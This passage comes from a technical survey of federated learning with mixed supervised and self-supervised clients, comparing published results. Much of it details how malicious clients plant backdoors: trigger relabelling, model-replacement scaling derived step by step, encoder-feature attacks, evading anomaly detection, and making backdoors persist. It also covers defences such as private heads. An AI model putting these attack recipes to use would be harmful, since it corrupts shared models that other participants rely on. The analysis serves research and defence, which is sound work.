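In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave every client labels for 5% of its images, an arrangement that *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls "Label-at-All-Client". Each client can then train on both losses, so the clients no longer differ in objective. With far fewer labels in total, FedAvg with FixMatch reached 75.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.6% when four of the ten clients had all their labels. The result also held on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST but reversed on CIFAR-100, where 5% of the labels amounts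 to about 25 images per class. This suggests that separating the objectives does harm, but the skewed data could also explain the difference, since four clients may have few examples of some classes, whereas labels spread over all ten cover every class.

*FedFusion* (Kahenga, Bagula and colleagues, 2025), a more recent experiment, shows how much that coverage can matter. Its federation is mixed in the strict sense. Labelled clients train an encoder with a classification head, while unlabelled clients train the same encoder with a head that predicts an image's rotation. Clients send only their encoders, and the server averages them, weighted by data size. In a second stage, the server distributes a full classifier, and unlabelled clients train its head on confident pseudo-labels.

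This was tested on five collections of digit images, one per client. With labels for MNIST, USPS and synthetic digits, the first stage reached 76.3% accuracy on the unlabelled SVHN client. When MNIST-M labels replaced those for the synthetic digits, accuracy fell 18.5 points to 57.8%, although the number of labelled clients and the objectives stayed the same. Synthetic digits are presumably more useful than MNIST-M for learning to recognise the house numbers in SVHN.

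Kahenga and colleagues also varied the number of labelled chest X-rays, with two labelled clients and one unlabelled. When the number of labelled images fell from 603 to 121, first-stage accuracy fell from 96.8% to 87.8%. With about 600 labelled images but only one class on each labelled client, first-stage accuracy was 94.4%, and the second stage raised it to 96.0%. The test set had only 267 images, so differences of a point or two mean little. These results show that a server can average encoders trained for different objectives and get a useful model, but not whether the unlabelled clients helped, because the comparison didn't include a run with only the labelled clients.

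*Separate but Together* (Tzinis, Casebeer and colleagues, 2021) varied the mix of objectives directly. It trained a network to remove noise from speech with 64 clients, and no speaker appeared on more than one client. Each client adds a separate noise recording to noisy speech, and the network splits the mixture into one speech signal and two noise signals. A supervised client has the clean speech and compares each output with the correct signal. An unsupervised client checks only that the speech output and one noise output add up to the original noisy recording, and that the other noise output matches the noise it added.

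The experiments used supervised shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and the paper gives figures for three of them. The scores are improvements in decibels over the noisy input.

| Supervised clients | One noise source | Two noise sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 8.9 | 10.5 |
| 100% | 9.3 | 10.9 |

With one noise source, supervising the first half of the clients gained 0.9 decibels, and supervising the other half gained 0.4. The even mix therefore did better than the midpoint between no supervision and full supervision, so mixing the objectives did not obviously hurt performance. But the sweep doesn't show whether unsupervised clients helped or hurt at any step, because the total stayed at 64 clients and no run left the unsupervised ones out. The objectives were also unusually similar, since both losses used the same measure of error and trained the whole network, which isn't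 true of cross-entropy and a contrastive loss.

### Filtering pseudo-labels

Pseudo-labels bring the objectives closer together, but wrong ones can leave the model less accurate than if the unlabelled clients had been left out. Wicaksana, Yan and colleagues (2022) showed this in *FedMix* for models that outline tumours in breast ultrasound images. Only the smallest of their three clients had outlines drawn by experts. Each client trained two networks that learned from each other's outlines. An unlabelled image was used only if the two outlines overlapped with a Dice score of at least 0.9, where 1 means identical.

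A model trained on the labelled client alone had an average Dice score of 78.5 out of 100. Adding the unlabelled clients with the filter raised the score to 80.8, while adding them without it lowered the score to 37.7. Full labelling gave 85.7. All the clients minimised the same loss, so the drop to 37.7 must come from wrong outlines rather than different objectives. The server has to trust each client to apply the filter.

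Strict filters also slow training down. In *FedAnchor*, Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured this in a related setting where only the server has labels. They ran SemiFL, an earlier method, on CIFAR-10 with 500 labelled images on the server and 500 unlabelled images on each client, and on average fewer than 25 images per client passed the confidence threshold. Their method instead compares each image's features with those of the server's labelled images and assigns the most similar class, so clients can use all their images. It converged faster and reached higher accuracy than earlier methods, but it needs a labelled dataset that the server can trust.

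The averaging rule matters too. *FRIEREN* (2025), which presents a system for image segmentation, reports that plain FedAvg could become unstable when clients had only unlabelled data. The remedy was to lower each client's learning rate during local training and have the server average the shared model over successive rounds.

### Weighting clients by their losses

FedMix also changes how much each client counts. If client $i$ holds a share $c_i$ of the data, its weight is

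$$w_i = \frac{c_i + \lambda d_i}{\sum_j (c_j + \lambda d_j)}, \qquad d_i = \frac{(\Delta L_i)^\beta}{\sum_j (\Delta L_j)^\beta}$$

where $\Delta L_i$ comes from the training loss that the client reports. Wicaksana and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10, so the reported losses determine ten elevenths of the total weight. A client that inflates its report can take over most of the average.

The weighting helped only slightly, raising the Dice score from 80.8 to 81.8 on breast tumours and from 86.2 to 86.9 on skin lesions. It also added 1.1 points on breast tumours when every client had expert outlines, so it doesn't seem to correct a problem specific to missing labels. Part of the gain may come from giving smaller clients more weight. The labelled breast client held 11% of the images, but its weight would be 31% if all clients reported equal losses.

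This kind of weighting would be harder to justify in a mixed federation, where the losses have no common unit. *L-DAWA* (Rehman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier rule that favours low losses by weighting each client by $\exp(-L_k)$. Under this rule, a supervised client with a cross-entropy of 0.5 would count 90 times as much as a self-supervised client with a contrastive loss of 5.0, even if both had trained well.

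In L-DAWA, the server scales each client's contribution to a layer by the cosine similarity between the client's weights for that layer and those of the previous shared model. It doesn't use reported losses or data sizes. With SimCLR on ten clients, this raised linear-evaluation accuracy on unevenly split CIFAR-10 from 67.6% to 69.3% after ten rounds. Every client used self-supervised training, so the result doesn't show how the rule affects a supervised minority.

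### Sharing features instead of weights

Clients can also learn from each other without averaging weights. *Federated Self-supervised Learning for Heterogeneous Clients* (Makhija, Ho and Ghosh, 2022) introduces Hetero-SSFL, a method for self-supervised clients with different network architectures. The server gives every client the same 5,000 unlabelled images. Each client sends back its features for these images, and the server combines them into a table of how similar each pair of images is on average. Clients then train on their own data with an extra loss term that compares their similarities with the table.

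The comparison uses centred kernel alignment (CKA). For feature matrices $A_i$ and $A_j$ with one row per shared image, it is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert A_j^\top A_i \rVert_F^2}{\lVert A_i^\top A_i \rVert_F\, \lVert A_j^\top A_j \rVert_F}$$

The similarity measure ranges from 0 to 1 and works even when the networks produce different numbers of features. The published loss adds this similarity, so minimising the loss would push the clients apart. The intended penalty is presumably the opposite of the similarity.

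With five clients holding different CIFAR-10 classes, Hetero-SSFL reached 90.3% accuracy under linear evaluation, compared with 78.1% for averaging BYOL models and 94.3% for training BYOL on pooled data. On CIFAR-100, its lead over FedEMA, the best alternative, fell from 5.9 points with five clients to 1.3 with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Some of the gain may come from the shared images, which methods that average weights don't need.

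CKA doesn't require labels, so supervised clients could in principle join, but Makhija and colleagues tested only self-supervised ones. The server would have to trust that the shared images represent the clients' data and that clients report their features honestly.

In *FedMust* (Moradi, Abrahamsen and Elschot, 2026), four clients hold CT scans, and each client has labels for a different organ. Each client trains a teacher network for its organ, and all the clients then train a common encoder to reproduce the teachers' features on all their scans. This gave an average improvement of about 13% over models trained for single organs. Only one client has labels for each organ, so all the clients depend on that client's teacher.

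### Limiting the influence of unlabelled clients

Ren, Gan and Yu (2026), in *FedUDG*, combine several of these ideas. Only labelled clients train for the first ten rounds. After that the server averages the labelled and unlabelled clients separately, and combines the two encoders as

$$G = (1 - \alpha)\, G_{\text{labelled}} + \alpha\, G_{\text{unlabelled}}$$

The classifier follows the same rule. The weight $\alpha$ rises gradually to at most 0.5. In one test with 12 labelled and 24 unlabelled clients, an equal average over all clients would have given the unlabelled group two thirds of the weight.

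The model also keeps a reference direction for each class, called an anchor, which only labelled clients update. An unlabelled image gets a pseudo-label only if the classifier and the anchors both predict the same class with high confidence. Unlabelled clients still train on the other images, using a self-supervised loss that compares the features of two altered copies of each image.

Ren and colleagues tested FedUDG and eight other methods on a kind of image that no client had trained on, such as sketches when the clients had trained on photographs and paintings. FedUDG had the highest average accuracy in 12 of 13 settings. Because it changes the schedule, the weights and the losses together, the ranking alone doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from reducing conflict between objectives.

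The cap limits the damage from bad pseudo-labels, but the server must still trust clients that say they have true labels, because only those clients set the anchors. Ren and colleagues assume that every client trains as instructed.

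## How is a backdoor planted by a supervised client, and how by a self-supervised one?

A malicious client with labels teaches the classifier to connect a trigger with a label. A client without labels trains the encoder to give triggered images the features of a target class, so that any classifier later built on the encoder assigns them to that class. A single malicious client can be enough for either attack. All the results below come from federations whose honest clients share one objective, so none measures a backdoor in a federation with mixed objectives.

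### Relabelling triggered images

Suppose an attacker wants the shared model to call every image with a small white square a bird. It adds the square to some of its training images, changes their labels to "bird" and trains with cross-entropy as usual. If $\Delta$ is the trigger and $t$ the target class, the loss on a batch with clean images $C$ and poisoned images $P$ is

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in C} \ell_{\text{CE}}(x, y) \;+\; \sum_{x \in P} \ell_{\text{CE}}(x \oplus \Delta,\, t)$$

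where $x \oplus \Delta$ means image $x$ with the trigger added.

At first the model might give "bird" a probability of 0.01 for a triggered photo of a truck, which makes the loss about 4.6. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability of that class, minus one if it is the labelled class. Here it is −0.99 for "bird", so a training step raises that score sharply. The triggered images show trucks, cats and ships and have only the square in common, so the easiest way for the network to lower the second sum is to let the square alone raise the score for "bird".

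The first sum rules out the even easier solution of labelling every input a bird. Bagdasaryan and colleagues recommend mixing correctly labelled and backdoored inputs in every batch so that the network learns to tell them apart. With a natural trigger such as a racing stripe, the attacker changes only the labels.

### Model replacement

Averaging dilutes this attack. If ten clients take part in a round, an unscaled update moves the shared model only a tenth of the way towards the attacker's model. The other nine clients have no triggered images, so their training does not reinforce the backdoor, and their later updates can erase it.

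An attacker that can edit its weights can compensate. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the server's rule as

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

where $G^t$ is the shared model, $L_i^{t+1}$ is the model that client $i$ sends back, $n$ is the total number of clients, $m$ is the number in the round and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. Setting $\eta = n/m$ gives a plain average. Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model $X$ and wants the next shared model to equal it. Setting $G^{t+1} = X$ and solving for the attacker's own submission $L_a$ gives

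$$L_a = G^t + \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - G^t\right) - \sum_{i \neq a} \left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

The attacker can't see the honest updates in the last sum. Once the shared model has nearly converged, however, they are small and tend to cancel, so the attacker can leave them out and send

$$L_a \approx G^t + \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - G^t\right)$$

This method is called model replacement. When the server applies its rule to this submission, the new shared model is $X$ plus the honest clients' ordinary progress for that round. Under plain averaging, the scaling factor $n/\eta$ is $m$, the number of clients in the round. If the server weights clients by their number of examples, the factor is the total number of examples in the round divided by the attacker's own. A client with 100 of 1,000 images would multiply its update by 10, and one with 900 would multiply it by about 1.1.

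Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a single attacker, selected for one round, could raise accuracy on the backdoor task to 100%. This attack requires an unusually large update. To hide it, they also trained backdoored models with an extra loss term that penalises whatever the server's anomaly detector would flag.

The derivation does not depend on how the attacker trained $X$, so a client that sends only an encoder can scale its update in the same way once it has a way to plant a backdoor in one.

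### Giving triggered images the wrong features

Relabelling images has no effect in SimCLR because the loss does not use labels. The attacker instead makes the features of triggered images resemble those of a target class and relies on the later classifier to assign those images to that class.

Consider a linear classifier that gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot h + b_c$ for an image with features $h$. Suppose it correctly places a target image with features $h^*$ in class $t$, and that the score for $t$ exceeds the score for class $c$ by a margin $m_c$. It will also place a triggered image with features $h'$ in class $t$ if, for every other class $c$,

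$$\lVert h' - h^* \rVert < \frac{m_c}{\lVert w_t - w_c \rVert}$$

The attacker doesn't know the classifier's weights, since nobody has trained it yet. But the closer $h'$ is to $h^*$, the more classifiers satisfy the condition.

Researchers first developed self-supervised backdoors for encoders trained on pooled data. SSL-Backdoor (Saha et al., 2022) adds a patch to unlabelled images of the target class only. Suppose the target is "dog". Training takes two random crops of each poisoned photo and pulls their features together. If one crop contains the patch and the other shows only the dog, the encoder learns to associate the patch with dogs.

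Zhang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *BADFSS* that this depends on chance. If the two random crops are independent and each includes the patch with probability $q$, exactly one includes it with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at most one half. CorruptEncoder, a later attack, composes its poisoned images to make that outcome more likely.

These attacks poison only the data, whereas BadEncoder (2022) changes the encoder directly. The attacker fine-tunes a clean pre-trained encoder until triggered images have the features of a chosen reference image. Additional loss terms keep the encoder's behaviour on clean images unchanged. CTRL (2023) returned to poisoning data, but it uses a trigger that people can hardly see instead of a visible patch.

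These attacks are all weaker in a federation. Zhang and colleagues tested several on CIFAR-10 with five clients, one of them malicious. The attack success rate was 31.5% for SSL-Backdoor, 49.2% for CorruptEncoder and 60.4% for BadEncoder. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakening of BadEncoder to a mismatch between the backdoored encoder and the shared one, which reduces the attacker's influence on the averaged model.

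### Five attacks on self-supervised federations

The first of the federated attacks, by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *BAGEL*, applies BadEncoder's approach in every round. Let $f$ be the shared encoder that the attacker receives, $\tilde f$ the version it trains and $a$ a reference image from the target class. For one target, it minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\text{sim}\big(\tilde f(x \oplus \Delta), \tilde f(a)\big)\right] - \text{sim}\big(f(a), \tilde f(a)\big) - \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\text{sim}\big(f(x), \tilde f(x)\big)\right]$$

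where $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The first term pulls triggered images towards the reference image. The second keeps the reference image where the shared encoder puts it, so that the attacker moves the triggered images and not the target. The third keeps clean images in place, which protects clean accuracy.

Huang and colleagues attacked three downstream tasks at once, including recognizing house numbers and traffic signs, using only one reference image per task. Three malicious clients took part in every round alongside seven honest ones. The attack success rate was higher in every test when each malicious client targeted one task than when each targeted all three. With evenly split data, the gain was 12 points on house numbers but only 0.2 on traffic signs.

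BADFSS doesn't leave the crops to chance. The attacker controls its own training code, so it makes sure that the trigger appears in only one of the two views. It also marks which of its local images belong to the same class, and trains on the poisoned set with a supervised contrastive loss:

$$L_{\text{poison}} = \frac{1}{|B_p|} \sum_{i \in B_p} \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p / \tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a / \tau)}$$

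Here $B_p$ is the set of views from the poisoned data, and $P(i)$ contains the other views in the batch with the same class label as view $i$. SimCLR treats other images of the same class as negatives, but BADFSS treats them as positives. All poisoned images of the target class carry the trigger, so the loss pulls the trigger and the class into one tight cluster. The attacker therefore trains on a partly supervised objective while the honest clients train on a self-supervised one.

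Next, the attacker reduces the mismatch that weakened BadEncoder. It averages each layer's squared activations over all channels to produce a map, and trains its encoder to match the shared encoder's maps on clean images. On triggered images, it trains the encoder to match the maps of a frozen copy of the backdoored encoder, so that the alignment doesn't erase the backdoor. Without this step, ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.1% to 78.1% and clean accuracy from 80.5% to 74.0%. Adding the step to BadEncoder raised that attack's ASR from 60.4% to 78.9%, so much of BADFSS's advantage comes from staying close to the shared model.

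The trigger in BADFSS is a visible patch. In *IPBA*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tried replacing it with subtle triggers from earlier attacks and found that most failed. With an encoder trained on STL-10, another set of photographs, and a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a trigger that slightly warps the image had an ASR of 11.5%, compared with 12.8% in the same test without an attack. They argue that subtle triggers fail because they resemble the random changes that contrastive training makes to its images, such as shifts in colour. The encoder learns to ignore these changes, so it also ignores triggers that look like them.

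IPBA therefore trains a small network to generate the trigger, with three aims:

- Triggered images should have the features of the target class.
- Their colours should differ from those of the randomly altered images.
- Their features should have nearly the same overall distribution as those of clean images, so that they don't stand out.

The published objective adds the colour difference to a loss that the network minimises. This would shrink the difference, so a minus sign is presumably missing. Removing the colour term cut the attack success rate from 99.9% to 42.3%, while removing the feature term cut it to 9.7%.

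Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *HPE*, aimed to get more out of few poisoned images and to make the backdoor last. HPE invents extra positive examples directly in feature space. It groups stored features into clusters, picks a cluster centre $P$ and moves the features $v$ of a triggered image part of the way towards it:

$$v^H = \frac{\sin((1-s)\Phi)}{\sin \Phi}\, v + \frac{\sin(s\Phi)}{\sin \Phi}\, P$$

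The angle between $v$ and $P$ is $\Phi$, and $s$ runs from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way to $P$). The attacker stops while $v^H$ is still closest to the centre nearest $v$. If $v$ lies exactly on its own centre and no third centre interferes, $s$ can go up to one half. The points $v^H$ are hard positives because they belong to the same cluster as $v$ but lie far from $v$. A second loss term treats all images with the same trigger as positives for one another.

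The HPE attacker makes the backdoor last by keeping its model within a fixed distance of the shared one and changing only the weights that training on clean data changes least. Honest clients are then less likely to overwrite those weights. HPE can also use model replacement, but the scaling factor in the published formula seems wrong. If the denominator is the other clients' total data, the formula only doubles the update, whereas five clients with equal amounts of data would require a factor of five.

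The attackers in Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ADCA*, work as a coalition. Each adds a different piece of the trigger to its images and trains with losses based on BadEncoder's. The coalition then merges its members' updates privately. If $u_t$ is its merged model in round $t$, $d_j$ the update from member $j$ and $\omega_j$ that member's weight, the next merged model is

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \frac{\omega_1 d_1 + \dots + \omega_M d_M}{\omega_1 + \dots + \omega_M}$$

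The weight $\omega_j$ is larger when member $j$'s parameters resemble those of the other members and of the last shared model. Attackers start the next round from this merged model rather than the shared one, where honest updates have diluted the backdoor. The coalition therefore runs its own small federation, which requires a private channel between its members.

The table shows results without any defence, in per cent. All use evenly or nearly evenly split data and a classifier for CIFAR-10. BADFSS also trained its encoder on CIFAR-10, while the other four trained theirs on STL-10. In the BAGEL row, each attacker has one task.

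| Attack | Malicious clients | Poisoned data | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 3 of the 10 in each round | Not stated | 77.1 | 76.9 | 96.1 |
| BADFSS | 1 of 5 | 1% | 81.0 | 80.5 | 96.1 |
| IPBA | 1 of 5 | 1% | 85.2 | 87.2 | 99.9 |
| HPE | 1 of 5 | 1% | 84.8 | 84.9 | 99.0 |
| ADCA | 5 of 25, with 10 chosen per round | Not stated | 83.6 | 82.8 | 94.9 |

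For the four attacks tested with STL-10 encoders, 11 to 13% of triggered images were classified as the target class even without an attack. In BAGEL's test on house numbers, this baseline was 30.9%, so the attack added about 60 points to reach an ASR of 90.4%.

The 1% poisoning rate in BADFSS understates how much of the malicious client's data is poisoned, because it is a share of the whole federation's data. On CIFAR-10 it amounts to 500 images, which is 5% of the malicious client's data and half of its images of the target class. The attackers' share of the average is also large. It is 30% in BAGEL and 20% in BADFSS, IPBA and HPE, and in ADCA it averages 20% if the server selects clients at random. By contrast, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used scaled updates and needed only 0.01% of participants in their word-prediction test.

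Zhang and colleagues also tested BADFSS with 80 clients, 8 per round, and measured an ASR of 92.2%. But they put the single attacker into every round, so it contributed an eighth of each round's average. Under random selection, it would take part in only one round in ten. Their tests of less frequent attacks give a better idea of the ASR in that case. With five clients, attacking every eighth round gave an ASR of 84.6%, and attacking every sixteenth gave 72.8%. Scaling the update raised the second figure to 85.4%.

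Small differences in clean accuracy probably mean little. Under IPBA, accuracy rose by 2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7.5 in a separate test on house numbers. A backdoor has no obvious reason to improve a model, so runs may vary by several points. If so, we can't conclude from these figures that an attack lowers accuracy by less than a point.

The comparisons between attacks are not independent either. Jiale Zhang, first author of *BADFSS*, also co-wrote the papers on IPBA, HPE and ADCA. Those papers report ASRs of 61 to 68% for BADFSS when re-run with an STL-10 encoder and a CIFAR-10 classifier, far below the original 96.1%. Wang and colleagues explain in the HPE paper that BADFSS assumes the encoder and classifier use the same dataset. The HPE and IPBA tests also used a learning rate of 0.001 instead of the original 0.032, so the change of dataset may not explain the whole drop.

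### More pieces or more attackers?

ADCA's split trigger builds on the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which was designed for supervised federations. In DBA, four clients each train on one piece of a trigger, and the attacker later uses the whole trigger. Papers on such attacks report that splitting the trigger makes a backdoor stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out that the usual test compares four attackers holding pieces with one attacker holding the whole trigger. None of the nineteen studies they examined tested the same attackers with both a split trigger and a whole one.

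They ran the missing comparison on supervised image classifiers, with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. They tested one attacker using the whole trigger, four attackers each using the whole trigger, and four attackers each using one piece of it. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every configuration and with every random seed, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same opportunity to tune their training.

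Lian and colleagues also reproduced DBA's original setting, in which the attackers take turns sending scaled updates and then stop. After 100 further rounds of honest training, four attackers that each used a piece of the trigger retained 8.5 points more ASR than one attacker that had sent a single update, which matches DBA's reported advantage. But four attackers that each used the whole trigger retained 22.8 points more, and one attacker that sent four updates came within 6.1 points of those four. Most of the gain credited to DBA therefore comes from the number of malicious updates.

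Splitting the trigger does help in some layouts. DBA places its pieces a few pixels apart, and on CIFAR-10 that split trigger ended 9.6 points behind the whole one after 100 honest rounds. When Lian and colleagues moved the pieces to the corners of the image, the split trigger ended 16.6 points ahead. Models trained on the pieces also don't need the whole trigger, because they learn several triggers that each work fairly well. In the same study, the best single piece typically reached 86% of the full trigger's ASR, compared with 19% for models trained on the whole trigger.

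ADCA was not among the nineteen studies, and it is not yet known whether these findings apply to self-supervised training. Wang and colleagues compared ADCA with whole-trigger attacks such as BadEncoder and BADFSS, but did not state how many attackers those had. Their test of ADCA's two components is more informative. The full attack had an ASR of 96.3%. Removing one component lowered it to 87.2% and removing the other lowered it to 69.6%, but the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which removal gave which result. Splitting the trigger therefore added either about 9 points or about 27. A gain of 9 points is within the range that Lian and colleagues measured for supervised models, and 27 is well above it.

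The two papers also report different effects of layout. In ADCA, ASR fell sharply when the pieces sat in the four corners. Wang and colleagues suggest that a convolutional network processes small regions and can't combine distant pieces. The supervised models were also convolutional, but the attack on them worked better with corners, perhaps because each piece worked on its own. Random cropping might explain the difference, since a crop often removes the corners of an image, but neither paper tested this.

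### How the two routes compare

A supervised attacker needs to know only a label that the federation already uses, which it can attach to any image. A self-supervised attacker has no labels, so it needs examples of the target class. One image per target was enough for BAGEL, but the attack's success also depended on the attacker's other images. Huang and colleagues gave honest clients CIFAR-10 images and varied what the attackers trained on. When each attacker had one task, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 63.2% with a set of animal photographs and 95.9% with ImageNet32, a much larger and more varied collection. A BADFSS attacker must also know which of its images belong together.

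The attacker's data may not contain the target class. HPE takes its target images from the malicious client's local data, yet its reported attack success rate is above 91% on traffic signs with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, which has no traffic sign class. If all triggered images end up with similar features, a classifier will probably give them the same label, but it is unclear how the attacker could choose that label in advance. BAGEL avoids this problem by collecting its reference image from the later task.

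How long a backdoor lasts seems to depend more on the design of the attack than on whether the attacker had labels. Lian and colleagues cite a supervised attack with fourteen malicious clients that kept an ASR of 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs after 120 rounds of honest training. Among self-supervised attacks, HPE's ASR fell from 99.4% to 96.1% over 100 honest rounds, while that of a patch attack from the paper on EmInspector, a defence for self-supervised federations, fell from 95.8% to 58.7% in the same test. BAGEL's attackers sent one update scaled by 100 every 100 rounds, and ASR jumped each time and then declined until the next attack. These experiments used different data, models and numbers of attackers, so they can't show which route lasts longer.

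Twelve of the nineteen studies that Lian and colleagues examined never tested the model after the attackers stopped, so they don't show how long the backdoor lasts. The tests of BADFSS and IPBA with less frequent attacks have the same limitation, because the attackers kept returning.

The two kinds of backdoor differ most clearly when someone trains a new classifier on the encoder. The supervised loss only requires the current head to give triggered images the target label. Their features need not resemble those of the target class, as long as they fall on the right side of that head's boundary, and a new head trained on clean images may draw the boundary elsewhere. A backdoor in an encoder has to survive this step to work. All five attacks did, and BAGEL's backdoor carried over from one encoder to three different tasks. But these tests froze the encoder and trained only the new classifier.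 Fine-tuning the encoder on clean labelled data would change the features that carry the backdoor, and Huang and colleagues left that case for future work.

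## Can a backdoor planted under one objective reach clients that train under another?

A backdoor planted under one objective can probably reach clients that train under another, although no published study seems to have tested this in a federation that mixes end-to-end supervised and self-supervised honest clients. The HPE attack (Wang et al., 2026) targets federations whose honest clients are all self-supervised. The closest experiments suggest that a backdoor can spread through whatever part of the network the clients share. Private classification heads can stop an attacker who only poisons data, but not one who also controls how its client trains.

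Any client that downloads the averaged encoder also gets whatever features the attacker has taught the encoder to produce for triggered images, regardless of the loss that client minimises. But the client predicts the attacker's chosen class only if its own head maps those features to that class. A self-supervised client has no classification head during training, so the backdoor has no visible effect there until someone adds one.

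### Can a server average supervised and self-supervised models?

A server can average any two encoders with the same architecture, and FedFusion got a useful model by averaging encoders from supervised and self-supervised clients. The claim in the BADFSS paper that supervised models "can not be aggregated" with self-supervised ones is therefore wrong if taken literally. Zhang and colleagues gave it as the reason why supervised backdoor attacks don't apply to self-supervised federations.

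The appendix to the BADFSS paper claims only that mixing the two kinds of model may lower accuracy, hinder convergence or make the model collapse. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran four supervised attacks in a self-supervised federation on CIFAR-10. Constrain-and-scale is Bagdasaryan and colleagues' scaled attack. The figures are percentages.

| Supervised attack | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
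| Latent | 56.3 | 71.3 |
| LIRA | 54.8 | 69.6 |
| Constrain-and-scale | 59.3 | 29.5 |
| DBA | 61.5 | 43.7 |

Without an attack, accuracy was 77.4% when the final classifier had 1% of the labels and 81.0% when it had 10%. Each of the four attacks lowered accuracy by about 16 points or more, though the appendix doesn't give the share of labels used for them. The averaged encoder still performed far better than chance, and it carried the backdoors. The original version of BadEncoder, an attack designed for self-supervised encoders, reached an ASR of 60.4% or 68.6%, depending on the share of labels, and Latent and LIRA both had higher ASRs.

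Poor accuracy alone probably doesn't explain these attack success rates. If a model with 55% accuracy spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would misclassify only about 5% of the images from other classes as the target class.

It is less clear that the difference in objectives caused the drop in accuracy, because no run replaced the attacker with an honest supervised client. BadEncoder doesn't use cross-entropy, yet it reduced accuracy from 81.0% to 70.5% in the same federation. Planting a backdoor can therefore lower accuracy even when the attacker's objective resembles the honest clients'.

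In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a backdoor crossed objectives with much less damage. The BADFSS attacker used a supervised contrastive loss, while the honest clients ran one of six self-supervised methods. Two of these, BYOL and SimSiam, don't use negative examples, so the attacker's loss might have conflicted with theirs. The attack success rate was still 90.5% with BYOL and 92.7% with SimSiam, and clean accuracy was 83.3% and 80.9%. Zhang and colleagues credit the step that keeps the attacker's encoder close to the shared one. The experiment is the closest existing evidence that a backdoor can cross between objectives, but both sides were training encoders to match features, so their objectives differed less than a contrastive loss differs from cross-entropy.

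The attacker in *SPA* (2025) also departs from end-to-end supervised training, planting its backdoor without directly training the model to connect the trigger with a label. An attacker therefore doesn't need a loss that matches the task it wants to corrupt.

### When clients share the encoder but keep their own heads

Suppose an encoder produces a vector $h$ of two features, and each client's head, with weights $u$, predicts the target class when $u \cdot h > 0$. Clean images have features (1, 1) if they belong to the target class and (−1, −1) if they belong to the other class. The attacker's head has $u = (1, 0)$ and an honest client's head has $u = (0.5, 1)$. Both heads classify all clean images correctly.

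An attacker that trains only until its own head gives triggered images the target label can stop once their features reach (1, −1). The attacker's head gives these features a score of 1, but the honest client's head gives them −0.5 and still predicts the other class. If the attacker had moved the features to (1, 1), both heads would have predicted the target class, and so would any other head that classifies clean images of that class correctly.

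*Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) measured how much protection private heads give. All clients trained with labels and differed only in their data. In the CIFAR-10 tests, one of 100 clients was malicious and took part in every tenth round. It put triggers on half of its images and changed their labels, but did not otherwise interfere with training.

When clients shared a whole ResNet-18 through FedAvg, the attack success rate (ASR) was 89.2% for a small corner patch and 97.5% for a faint picture blended into the whole image. In FedRep, where clients share the encoder but keep their own heads, ASR stayed below 20% for the blended trigger and below 10% for the others. Triggered images still formed a single cluster in the shared encoder's features, so the encoder had learned to recognise the trigger. Honest clients' heads, trained only on clean images,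 had not learned to connect that cluster with the target label.

Personalizing each client's model doesn't protect against backdoors if the clients still share all the weights. Qin and colleagues tested several methods of this kind, and none gave real protection. Fine-tuning the whole network on a client's clean data left the attack success rate unchanged even after 50 passes.

FedBN shares the head but keeps the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, private. On ResNet-18, it held the attack success rate below 20% when data were split unevenly across clients but gave no protection when the split was even, so it seems to work only when clients' private layers differ. Training with different losses might make these layers differ even if clients have the same images, but this has not been tested.

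Qin and colleagues also proposed a defence called Simple-Tuning. After training, each client replaces the shared head with a randomly initialised one and trains it on clean data with the encoder frozen. They compared this with retraining the existing head. The table gives ASR (%) on CIFAR-10 for models trained with FedAvg.

| Network and trigger | Before | Existing head retrained | New head |
|---|---|---|---|
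| ResNet-18, patch | 89.2 | 90.1 | 39.3 |
| ResNet-18, blended | 97.5 | 97.4 | 47.2 |
| Small network, patch | 76.5 | 71.0 | 6.4 |
| Small network, blended | 76.7 | 77.1 | 13.8 |

Retraining the existing head barely changed ASR, probably because that head already classified clean images well, so training on clean data did little to change its response to the trigger. A new head removed most of the backdoor in the small network, but much of it survived in ResNet-18. The attacker had only relabelled images and hadn't tried to make the backdoor survive a new head. An unlabelled client in a mixed federation could face the same problem if it trained its own classifier on a poisoned encoder.

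An attacker that controls its own training can do better. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *BapFL*, attacked FedPer, another supervised method with a shared encoder and private heads. They argue that ordinary attacks fail on FedPer because the attacker's head differs from those of honest clients. One reason is that the clients hold different data, and another is that training on poisoned images shifts the attacker's head even further away. Their attack deals with both problems by repeating these steps for each batch:

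1. Train the encoder and head on clean images with their correct labels.
2. Add random noise to the head's weights to imitate another client's head.
3. Hold this noisy head fixed and train only the encoder to make triggered images produce the target label.

If $\omega$ is the encoder, $\psi_a$ the attacker's head and $\tilde L_a$ the loss on triggered images with the target label, the third step minimises

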